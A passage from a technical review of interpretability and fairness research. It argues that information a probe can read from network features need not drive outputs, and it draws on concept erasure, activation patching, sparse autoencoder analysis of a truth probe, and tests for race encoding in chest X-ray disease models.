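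Their experiments drop these assumptions. As in the tense experiment, they trained classifiers on data with only one value of the property, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then erased the property with iterative projection, which should have made no difference. On MultiNLI, where the property was the presence of words like "never", accuracy fell to chance whenever the property and the label were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the properties, accuracy fell below 60%.

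Stopping erasure early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the property was sentence length, which agreed with the label 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before erasure started. Training a classifier on one value of a property doesn't strictly guarantee that it ignores the property, but here the researchers measured the growing dependence directly by changing the length.

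They proved a similar result for adversarial training. The adversary may be unable to distinguish an encoder that still holds the property from one that doesn't. If the first has a larger margin on the main task, training may select it. They recommend running any removal method on a classifier that doesn't use the property, to check that the method leaves the classifier unchanged. They also suggest judging the result by its accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails, compared with that of a classifier trained without the correlation.

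### What LEACE leaves behind

A correlation between the property and the task also causes problems for LEACE, even though it has no probe that could tilt. Suppose profession m and gender g are each +1 or −1, and they agree for 90% of people. The average of m is then 0.8 when g = +1 and −0.8 when g = −1. LEACE turns the features (m, g) into (m − 0.8g, 0). It subtracts the part of the profession feature that gender predicts, which statisticians call residualizing. The table shows the effect on a head that reads only the first feature.

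| Profession m | Gender g | Share of people | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0 for g = +1 and also 0 for g = −1, so the guarantee holds, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about gender. But the sign of the score still matches gender 90% of the time, because it still indicates the profession. The exact score reveals gender completely, since only people with g = +1 get 0.2 or −1.8. A head that did not use gender before erasure now gives scores close to zero to the 90% of people whose profession is the usual one for their gender. With a little noise in the features, many of them would be misclassified, and the erasure test would wrongly indicate that the head had relied on gender.

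None of this contradicts Belrose and colleagues, who claim only that linear probes will fail. They suspect that blocking every nonlinear probe would ruin the features unless one knew in detail how the data arose. Their fairness experiment shows why this limit matters. They erased gender from BERT's features for short biographies and measured how differently a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same job. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased features, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

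### Heads that recover an erased property

Whether a linear head can use a property that no linear probe can find depends on the number of classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They call features *guarded* against a property if probes of a given kind get almost no usable information about it.

They proved that guarded features give guarded predictions when the head has two classes. The proof uses simplified probes that output only two probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. Guarding against these probes is a stricter requirement than the one LEACE meets. In the profession example, a threshold at zero predicts gender correctly 90% of the time, so those features would not count as guarded.

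With four classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, suppose the examples form four clusters in a plane, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the property is +1 in the first and third clusters and −1 in the other two. The average feature vector is at the origin for both values of the property, so a linear probe can do no better than guess, and LEACE would leave the features unchanged. But a four-class head whose weights are those same four points assigns each cluster to its own class, so the predicted class reveals the property. This is possible because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is a linear function of the features.

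Ravfogel and colleagues, also using BERT and biographies, erased gender and then trained a head specifically to reveal it through its predicted classes. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked far less. The result with more classes is a worst case, because the experiment tested only heads built to leak. It shows that a many-class head can still reveal gender after linear erasure, but not that a typical one will reveal much.

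Erasure can also fail to affect a head that clearly needs the erased information. Rozanova and colleagues used inference problems in which one word is swapped for another, and the answer depends only on how the two words are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference. For example, "I saw a dog" entails "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" doesn't entail "I didn't see an animal". They erased these two properties from the last features of a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that got 79.8% of the problems right. Erasing either property changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3.

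They then erased the correct answer itself. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting it fell from 78% to about 41%, but the model still got 78.2% of the problems right. Only one of the five models they tested lost much accuracy, about 16.5 points.

Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When a property has only two or three values, the test removes few of the features' directions and leaves many more. They assume that the head is linear, but a linear head could hardly get 78% right from features on which linear probes get only 41%. The standard RoBERTa head has a hidden layer, which could use information that linear probes miss. That seems at least as likely an explanation. Either way, an unchanged score doesn't show that the model didn't use the property.

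They also suggest running the test in reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes found. Accuracy rose quickly, as expected, with the directions found for the answer itself and for the two properties combined. With those found for the direction of the context alone, it rose little faster than with random directions. Three random directions could match the full model or do far worse, so a single random control isn't enough.

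### Debiased models that encode the shortcut more clearly

Erasing a property from the features is difficult, so one could instead train the model not to rely on it. Inference models often learn shortcuts, such as answering "entailed" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. *Debiasing* methods first train a weak model that captures the shortcut, then train the main model with less weight on the examples that the weak model gets right. One of them multiplies the usual loss for each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.81 if that probability is 10%.

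Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, asked what this does to the features. They trained linear probes to predict whether the shortcut applies to a pair of sentences, and measured *compression*, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the features divided by the number needed with them. A compression of 1 means the features don't help. Compression is higher when a probe learns from fewer examples, so it is a better measure than accuracy of how accessible the information is.

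The table gives results for BERT on MultiNLI with two shortcuts. "Overlap" means all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and "subsequence" means they also appear in the same order. Accuracy is measured on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
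| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning with debiasing | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Debiasing made the model follow the shortcut much less often, but it also made the shortcut easier to read from the model's features. The last row shows the method with the highest compression, but all eight debiased models had higher compression than the ordinary one for both shortcuts. Increasing γ, which strengthens the debiasing, raised compression further. General grammatical properties such as tense and subject number became only slightly easier to read, if at all, so debiasing doesn't simply make everything easier to read.

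The pattern isn't universal. On SNLI, an earlier inference dataset, two debiasing methods made the overlap shortcuts less accessible than ordinary fine-tuning did. Models that resisted a shortcut better usually encoded it more clearly. This correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset and negative for negation words on MultiNLI, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

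One possible explanation for this result is that a model has to detect that all the words overlap in order to treat such pairs more carefully. Networks trained on Waterbirds also encoded the background in their features whether or not the head relied on it. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't erase the shortcut from the debiased models, so these models may use the information to correct for the shortcut, or they may not use it at all.

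## Transformers in which readable information does not drive the output

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as word-pieces or small squares of an image, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these vectors, partly through *attention*, which lets each token take in information from the others.

A property can therefore be readable at one token and layer while the output depends on a different token or layer. Erasing a property can reveal this, but it often damages other information too. *Activation patching* instead inserts a state that the network produced for another input. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers run the network on a source input and store its states. They then run it on a target input, replace the state at a chosen place with the stored one, and let the remaining layers continue. The effect is

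s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃))

where f is the network, x is the target input, S is the place, h̃ is the inserted state, and M is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between two logits. If the output moves towards the source's, later layers must respond to some difference between the old state and the new one. Researchers usually choose inputs that differ in only one respect, so that they know where the difference came from.

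### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a vision transformer that counts objects. They took a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and trained it on artificial images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted perfectly on both training and test images. Each object filled one or three image patches, so every image token covered either only object or only background. The head computes the count from an extra token, CLS, which does not correspond to any part of the image.

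For patching, Huang and Chang paired an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy of the image with B removed. They copied states in both directions, one layer at a time. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Token | Layers where patching changed the answer | Layers where a probe's accuracy exceeded 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Place of object B | Early | Final |
| Object A | Middle | Final |
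| CLS | Final | Middle onwards |

The result for A is surprising because A is in both images. Copying A's middle-layer state from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

In the final layers, the count is readable from the object tokens, but changing those tokens doesn't affect the answer. The architecture guarantees this after the last attention step, because nothing in an object token can then reach CLS, which makes its contents as irrelevant to the head as anything in the head's null space. The result is more informative slightly earlier, where attention could still have carried the count to CLS. In a test with four objects, patching object tokens no longer had an effect in the last three layers.

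The CLS token has a similar mismatch in the middle layers, where a probe can decode the count well but patching the token doesn't change the answer. The network may still use the count stored there. Later layers may keep writing information from the object tokens into CLS, and those tokens still reflect the original image in the patched run. Patching CLS and the object tokens together would help test this.

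The middle-layer object tokens show the opposite mismatch, because they can change the answer even though probes recover little from them. The weak probe result does not show that they lack the relevant information. Object A looks the same in both images, so any difference between its two states must come from B. The probe's task was also harder than the patch's. The probe was trained on about 750 images to predict the exact count, from one to ten, from one randomly chosen token, while the patch only had to transfer the difference between two particular images. A probe trained to distinguish one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

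The information in these tokens seems imprecise. When Huang and Chang took a rectangle's state from an image with three objects and inserted it into a run with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. With a four-object source, patching the rectangle and one square briefly gave 3, but patching the rectangle and any two squares never gave 4. They tentatively suggest that attention collects partial information from the object tokens in the middle layers and assembles the count in CLS.

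### States that the network never produces

A state copied from a real run may still be unnatural in the run that receives it. In the counting experiment, A's inserted state reflected the presence of B, while the other tokens came from an image without B. An ordinary image wouldn't produce that combination, so the network's response to it may differ from how it normally counts.

Patching only part of a vector can make the whole vector unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states of some class lie within a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the origin. They also found that three common intervention methods shift language models'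 states away from the natural ones.

Such a shift is harmless if it lies in the null space of whatever comes next. But it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct one with three ReLU units that read a four-number state h:

- unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

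The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. The intervention adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
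| First B, after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B states into A, as a researcher would hope. But it changes the first entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates, so the network never produces A this way without the intervention.

To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The most vulnerable method was *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose value researchers can swap between runs to change the answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100%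 of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways when those pathways drove some neurons outside their normal range. Two measures of the patched state's distance from natural states failed to identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Their AUCs on this task were 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, because those successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did.

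The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and for patches that copied a whole state the figure was 0.0% in every model and task. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal.

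But the test missed nearly all the successes that used planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those that used more conspicuous planted pathways. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against the conspicuous kind of artefact, but little evidence about the other kind.

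An inserted state can also have a delayed effect. In an extension of Grant and colleagues' example, the altered state produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where C wouldn't normally appear. A patch that seems to do nothing may therefore change the output on untested inputs.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Patching a whole token also doesn't show which part of its state affects the output. In the last layer, researchers can compare a probe's weights with the head's, as in the ultrasound study. Earlier in the network, no single weight matrix connects the state to the output, so comparing weights can't identify that part.

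Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe, which Bürger and colleagues published in 2024, is a single direction in the model's states. At layer 20 it separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, but this result doesn't show which of its components are responsible.

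To divide it up, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. This one had 16,384 directions, known as SAE features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the score of a probe with weights w is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE features by how closely dᵢ aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes in fᵢ affected the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16 features from the state by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

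| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, taking activation into account | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Strongest response to small changes | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The mismatch is clearest in the second and third rows of results. Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its score over three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more of the state's length, 13.9% compared with 5.7%, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain why removing the features high in both rankings changed more answers.

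The top row makes the paper's title look too strong. The researchers chose those features using only the probe and the model's states, without checking how the output responded, and removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. Judging a feature by its alignment alone fails because its activation also matters. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activation 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with alignment 0.2 and activation 5 adds 1.

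Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the features high in both rankings are where the probe direction has its effect. That is doubtful, because removing these features hardly moved the state along that direction. The features may change the answer mostly in other ways.

Removing these features also did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the rest, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for features high in both rankings and 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

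Other recent work finds directions that carry readable information but have weak or unselective effects on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover from all four models tested which broader concept a word belongs to. But in Qwen3 14B, changing the state along the directions found often did little to control the model's word predictions, even where recovery was reasonably accurate.

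In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. They removed the direction that separates a model's average text state from its average image state, then tested the model on text-only tasks. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation puzzles but rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions.

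Two of the models tested, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, use separate pathways to generate and understand images. Removing the direction computed from the generation pathway hurt spatial tasks more than the comparison tasks, by 16.8 and 8.0 points. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there hurt performance broadly. The models may still have used that information, but the researchers couldn't separate it from whatever else the models needed.

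### Information that may matter to later training

Patching and erasure test the network's current output, but information that doesn't affect that output might still affect how the network changes if training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied a related question about *checkpoints*, which are copies of a network saved during training. Truong treats similar responses to a disturbance in later training as evidence that two checkpoints are in the same training state.

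The networks were one-layer transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs and continued each one twice with identical data. One copy trained normally, and the other had its *weight decay*, a pressure towards smaller weights, tripled for 200 steps. The response was the difference between the two copies' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the checkpoint. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint with different data and calculated

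ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation)

where the two variances measure how much responses differ between checkpoints and between repeats of the same checkpoint. The values were 0.1334 and 0.00945, so ρ was 0.934. Differences between checkpoints were therefore much larger than the noise. After 2,000 steps, ρ had fallen to 0.53.

This calculation compared checkpoints within broad groups of similar weight size and training loss, so differences in size or loss within a group may explain some of the differences in response. Truong then computed 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, representations and optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), and removed what weight size, training loss and test loss could predict. Within a training run, the remainder predicted 10% to 18% of the remaining variation in response. Truong developed the analysis partly on the same data,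 so this result needs an independent test.

The measurements were less useful for matching checkpoints from different runs. Adding them seemed to find partners whose responses were 16.1% closer, but 30% of shuffled versions did at least as well when Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that size and loss couldn't predict. A quantity can be predictable from a set of measurements without determining which checkpoints are close together, because distances also depend on everything else in the set.

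The failure to match checkpoints across runs is weak evidence that the measurements contain no real signal. Truong argues that the matching test was probably sensitive enough because it detected an artificial signal added to the measurements. However, it did so only when that signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one the real measurements appeared to contain, so it could easily have missed a real signal of the measured size.

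The experiment compares whole networks and doesn't isolate a property that the output ignores, so it doesn't show that a nuisance variable in the head's null space will influence later training. It is still a reason to use the word "unused" more carefully, because networks with similar weight sizes and losses can respond differently to the same change in training. A patch with no effect is evidence only about the present output, for the tokens, layers and inputs tested. Further training can change what the network uses, as fitting a new head to the Waterbirds features did.

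## Patient race in chest X-ray models and the limits of the replaced-layer test

In medical imaging, the difference between encoding information and using it has practical consequences. Researchers could predict patients' race from the features of a network trained to detect disease, and warned that such networks probably use race in their decisions. Another group then ran the same probe on an encoder that had never been trained on X-rays, and the probe predicted race about as well.

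### Race predicted directly from scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. They treat race as a social category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, not as a biological one. They used three large sets of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private set from Emory University. The AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients were all between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same source, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from another of the three sources. Networks could also tell Black from White patients on chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96), mammograms (0.81) and X-rays of the neck (0.91).

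The networks might have been detecting something else that differs between the groups, so Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from several such variables alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density with age gave 0.61, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size combined reached only 0.65, compared with over 0.95 for the images. Networks could still predict race among patients with no recorded disease, within each range of body-mass index, and after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density.

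One result in their summary table fits this account less well. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75 for Black patients. Balancing the diseases may have left much less training data, but such a large drop makes it harder to dismiss disease as part of the explanation.

They couldn't trace the signal to any one part of the image either. Blanking out any one of nine squares made almost no difference. Networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. Noise and blurring reduced performance more, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 and 0.64 to 0.72 respectively.

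Gichoya and colleagues concluded that this ability "creates an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". If a model treated Black patients differently, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice. They also wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments don't test whether models use it. They inferred that from their own results and earlier reports that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups.

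### Race read from a disease detector

*Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), has more direct evidence. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network, to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR. They then froze the encoder and replaced the head with a new softmax layer, which they trained to predict race from the features. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients.

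A network trained to re-identify individual patients gave similar results, between 0.83 and 0.90. This second result is weaker evidence because re-identification required the same 1,509 patients to appear in both the training and the test data, so the new layer could have learned each patient's race individually.

Banerjee and colleagues took these results to mean that disease detectors probably pick up signs of race that nobody meant them to learn and then "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The journal article leaves this test out of its main results.

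### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, called the procedure the *supervised prediction layer information test*, or SPLIT. It is an ordinary linear probe of the last features. To explain what it can establish, they imagine blue and orange crosses and circles, each described by two features. A network learns to classify the colour, and SPLIT tests whether a new head can classify the shape.

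- In scenario A, colour depends only on the first feature and shape only on the second. A network trained on colour needs only the first feature. If it keeps nothing else, the new head can't recover shape.
- In scenario B, both tasks need both features but weight them differently, as in the earlier example with y + n and y − n. The new head can classify shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to the colour decision.
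- In scenario C, colour and shape are correlated, for example because most crosses are blue and most circles are orange. A boundary that separates the colours then largely separates the shapes too.

For a disease detector, disease corresponds to colour and race to shape. Glocker and colleagues consider a model in scenario B potentially safe, while one in scenario C may be using race. SPLIT gives a positive result in both scenarios, and a higher score doesn't distinguish them because even a perfect score is possible in scenario B. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race, and they compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity".

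The scenarios describe how two tasks are related, which can differ from what a model uses. An encoder in scenario A may pass on the second feature even though the colour task doesn't need it, and SPLIT will then succeed. In scenario C, a model's output can be correlated with race simply because the disease is. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, is recorded in 41% of the CheXpert scans from White patients and 33% of those from Black patients, so even a flawless detector's scores would be correlated with race.

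### The same probe on four encoders

Glocker and colleagues ran SPLIT on four versions of DenseNet-121. Two were trained to detect disease in CheXpert, one on all patients and one on White patients only. The third was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the fourth had random weights. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
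|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An encoder trained only on White patients can't have learned a correlation between race and disease, since race never varied in its training data. It scored nearly the same as the encoder trained on all patients, so a score near 0.78 need not come from such a correlation. Song and Shmatikov found the same pattern in gender classifiers trained on a single race.

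The ImageNet encoder, trained on everyday images, scored within about 0.01 of the encoder trained to recognise disease, which rules out training on X-rays as the reason race is readable. Disease training raised the score above that of the random encoder by 0.08 for White patients, 0.05 for Asian patients and 0.11 for Black patients. The rest of the score required no training.

SPLIT gave even higher scores for sex. The AUC exceeded 0.90 for the ImageNet encoder and for disease encoders trained on all patients or on men only. Results on MIMIC-CXR and with a ResNet-34 were similar.

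These comparisons undermine the inference from a SPLIT score that the disease model uses race, but they don't show that it doesn't. Two encoders can have the same SPLIT score even if only one stores race in directions that the disease head uses. Training on a racially mixed dataset could therefore lead a model to use race without raising its SPLIT score.

### Can SPLIT miss something that the model uses?

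SPLIT can be negative even when a model uses race, because SPLIT's new layer is linear. The claim of 100% sensitivity therefore isn't true in general. If the features are y and the product yn, as in an earlier example, a linear probe can't detect n, but a head with a hidden layer could multiply the two features and use n.

DenseNet-121 has a linear head, which rules out that case. But its decisions can still depend on race when SPLIT finds nothing, because applying a threshold to the score is a nonlinear step. Suppose an encoder produces a single feature, which the head uses directly as the disease score. The score is −1 or +1 in one racial group and −3 or +3 in the other, with both signs equally common. The average is zero in both groups, so a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, while a probe that squared the feature would identify the group every time. If a hospital calls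 every score above 2 positive, it flags half of the second group and nobody in the first.

A network can also use race before the last layer, just as the fetal ultrasound network might have corrected for the scanner in an earlier layer. If the correction completely removes the difference between the groups, SPLIT will be negative.

With 1,024 features, two groups are unlikely to have exactly equal averages by chance. Linear erasure is designed to make the averages equal, and adversarial training can also hide information from a simple probe. A negative result is therefore least trustworthy when someone has tried to remove race from the features, which is also when people are most likely to cite one. For ordinary encoders, the larger problem is that SPLIT is hardly ever negative. Every encoder that Glocker and colleagues tried gave a positive result, including the untrained one, so their experiments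 don't test SPLIT's sensitivity and suggest that its specificity is poor.

### Balancing the test patients

Since SPLIT can't settle the question, Glocker and colleagues combined three other methods. They began with the disparities that had caused the concern. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that models wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients.

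Glocker and colleagues gave each model one threshold for all patients, chosen so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with disease whom the model classifies as healthy. On CheXpert, the false positive rate was 23% for Black patients, compared with 20% for White and Asian patients.

Black patients in CheXpert are also five to eight years younger on average, and the model tends to score younger patients as healthier. To separate race from age, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set, drawing scans with replacement until the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease rate. The table gives results for CheXpert before and after resampling. The true positive rate is the share of scans with the condition in which the model detects it.

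| Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, false positive rate | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| Effusion, false positive rate | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Effusion, true positive rate | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Effusion, AUC | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

The disparity for "no finding" disappeared, so the make-up of the test set could explain it. On MIMIC-CXR it only shrank, with the false positive rate for Black patients falling from 0.25 to 0.21. The disparity for pleural effusion remained, as the models still missed more effusions in Black patients and produced fewer false positives for them.

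Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other model's dataset. The disparities stayed much the same, which they take as a sign that the test data are responsible rather than the model. But effusion is less common among Black patients in both datasets, which weakens this inference because the two models could have learned the same bias from different hospitals.

### The unexplained result for pleural effusion

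Glocker and colleagues write that their models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but the evidence for worse detection, as opposed to a shifted threshold, comes only from CheXpert. On the resampled MIMIC-CXR test set, the models distinguished effusion at least as well in Black patients (AUC 0.90) as in White (0.89) and Asian patients (0.88), but the common threshold was too high for Black patients.

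Even the CheXpert gap of 0.02 is uncertain. Before resampling, the 95% interval for the AUC in Black patients was 0.85 to 0.88, which overlaps the interval for White patients. After resampling, it was 0.84 to 0.85, but resampling can narrow an interval by repeating the same scans, without adding any patients.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) resampled whole patients instead, keeping each person's scans together. Among 117 chest X-ray models, covering effusion and 12 other findings, none had a significant racial difference in AUC within either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. However, a difference in CheXpert typically had to be about 0.065 to count as significant, so their test would have missed a gap of 0.02, and the results don't show that the models detect effusion equally well in every group. The unit of resampling matters because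 when Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race at random among patients and treated each image as independent, about half of their tests for a difference in false positive rates still came out significant.

Part of the disparity may lie in the labels. *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* reports that, in MIMIC-CXR, race helps predict the effusion label even when the X-ray, age and sex are known. This would happen if clinicians recorded the condition differently in different groups, or if the numerical summary of the X-ray left out some visible sign of effusion. Glocker and colleagues mention that systematic misdiagnosis may have caused errors in the labels, which resampling can't correct. They also note that there are fewer scans from Black patients to learn from, only 7% of the total in CheXpert.

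### Training on race and inspecting the features

Their second method was *multitask training*, in which they trained one encoder jointly with three heads, for disease, sex and race. Adding race labels did not improve disease detection, as it might have if race helped to detect disease. On CheXpert, the AUC for effusion was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary model, and on MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 for both.

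Glocker and colleagues report that race was much easier to read from the multitask model, whose AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than SPLIT's. If the ordinary model had already encoded race well enough for the labels to add nothing, SPLIT should have come close to the multitask model's AUC. The ordinary model therefore holds less readable information about race than a network can learn. The gap doesn't rule out that the model uses the information it has, and a weak signal may be enough to shift a score.

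For their third method, Glocker and colleagues inspected the features and scores directly. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most, and plotted the first four components for patients in the resampled test set. In the ordinary disease model, the first component separated sick patients from healthy ones, and the racial groups overlapped almost completely along it. In the multitask model, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth.

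They read this as a sign of scenario B, with race and disease in separate directions. But principal components are always perpendicular, so their being perpendicular is not evidence about race and disease. The useful observation is that racial groups hardly differ along the component that separates disease. Even so, SPLIT predicted race from the ordinary model with an AUC near 0.78, although the plots showed no obvious pattern. Plots of four components can therefore miss information that is in the features.

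The scores are better evidence because they are the head's output. Glocker and colleagues compared the distributions of the effusion score across racial groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects differences in shape or position. Black patients' scores differed from White patients' (p = 0.00025) and from Asian patients' (p < 0.0001), while White and Asian patients' scores did not differ significantly. Disease rates can't explain this, because resampling had made them equal. The model might be using race, or effusions might look different between groups, for example because they are smaller in one group or because more of its patients were lying down.

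Glocker and colleagues conclude that they found no strong evidence that the model used race, directly or indirectly, and that they could have missed weak associations. That seems right. One could compare the weights of the race probe with those of the effusion head, as the fetal ultrasound study did for scanners, or change the race-related part of the features and see whether the effusion score changes. Either would test the head more directly than training a different model or plotting a few components.

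### Confounders in heart ultrasound

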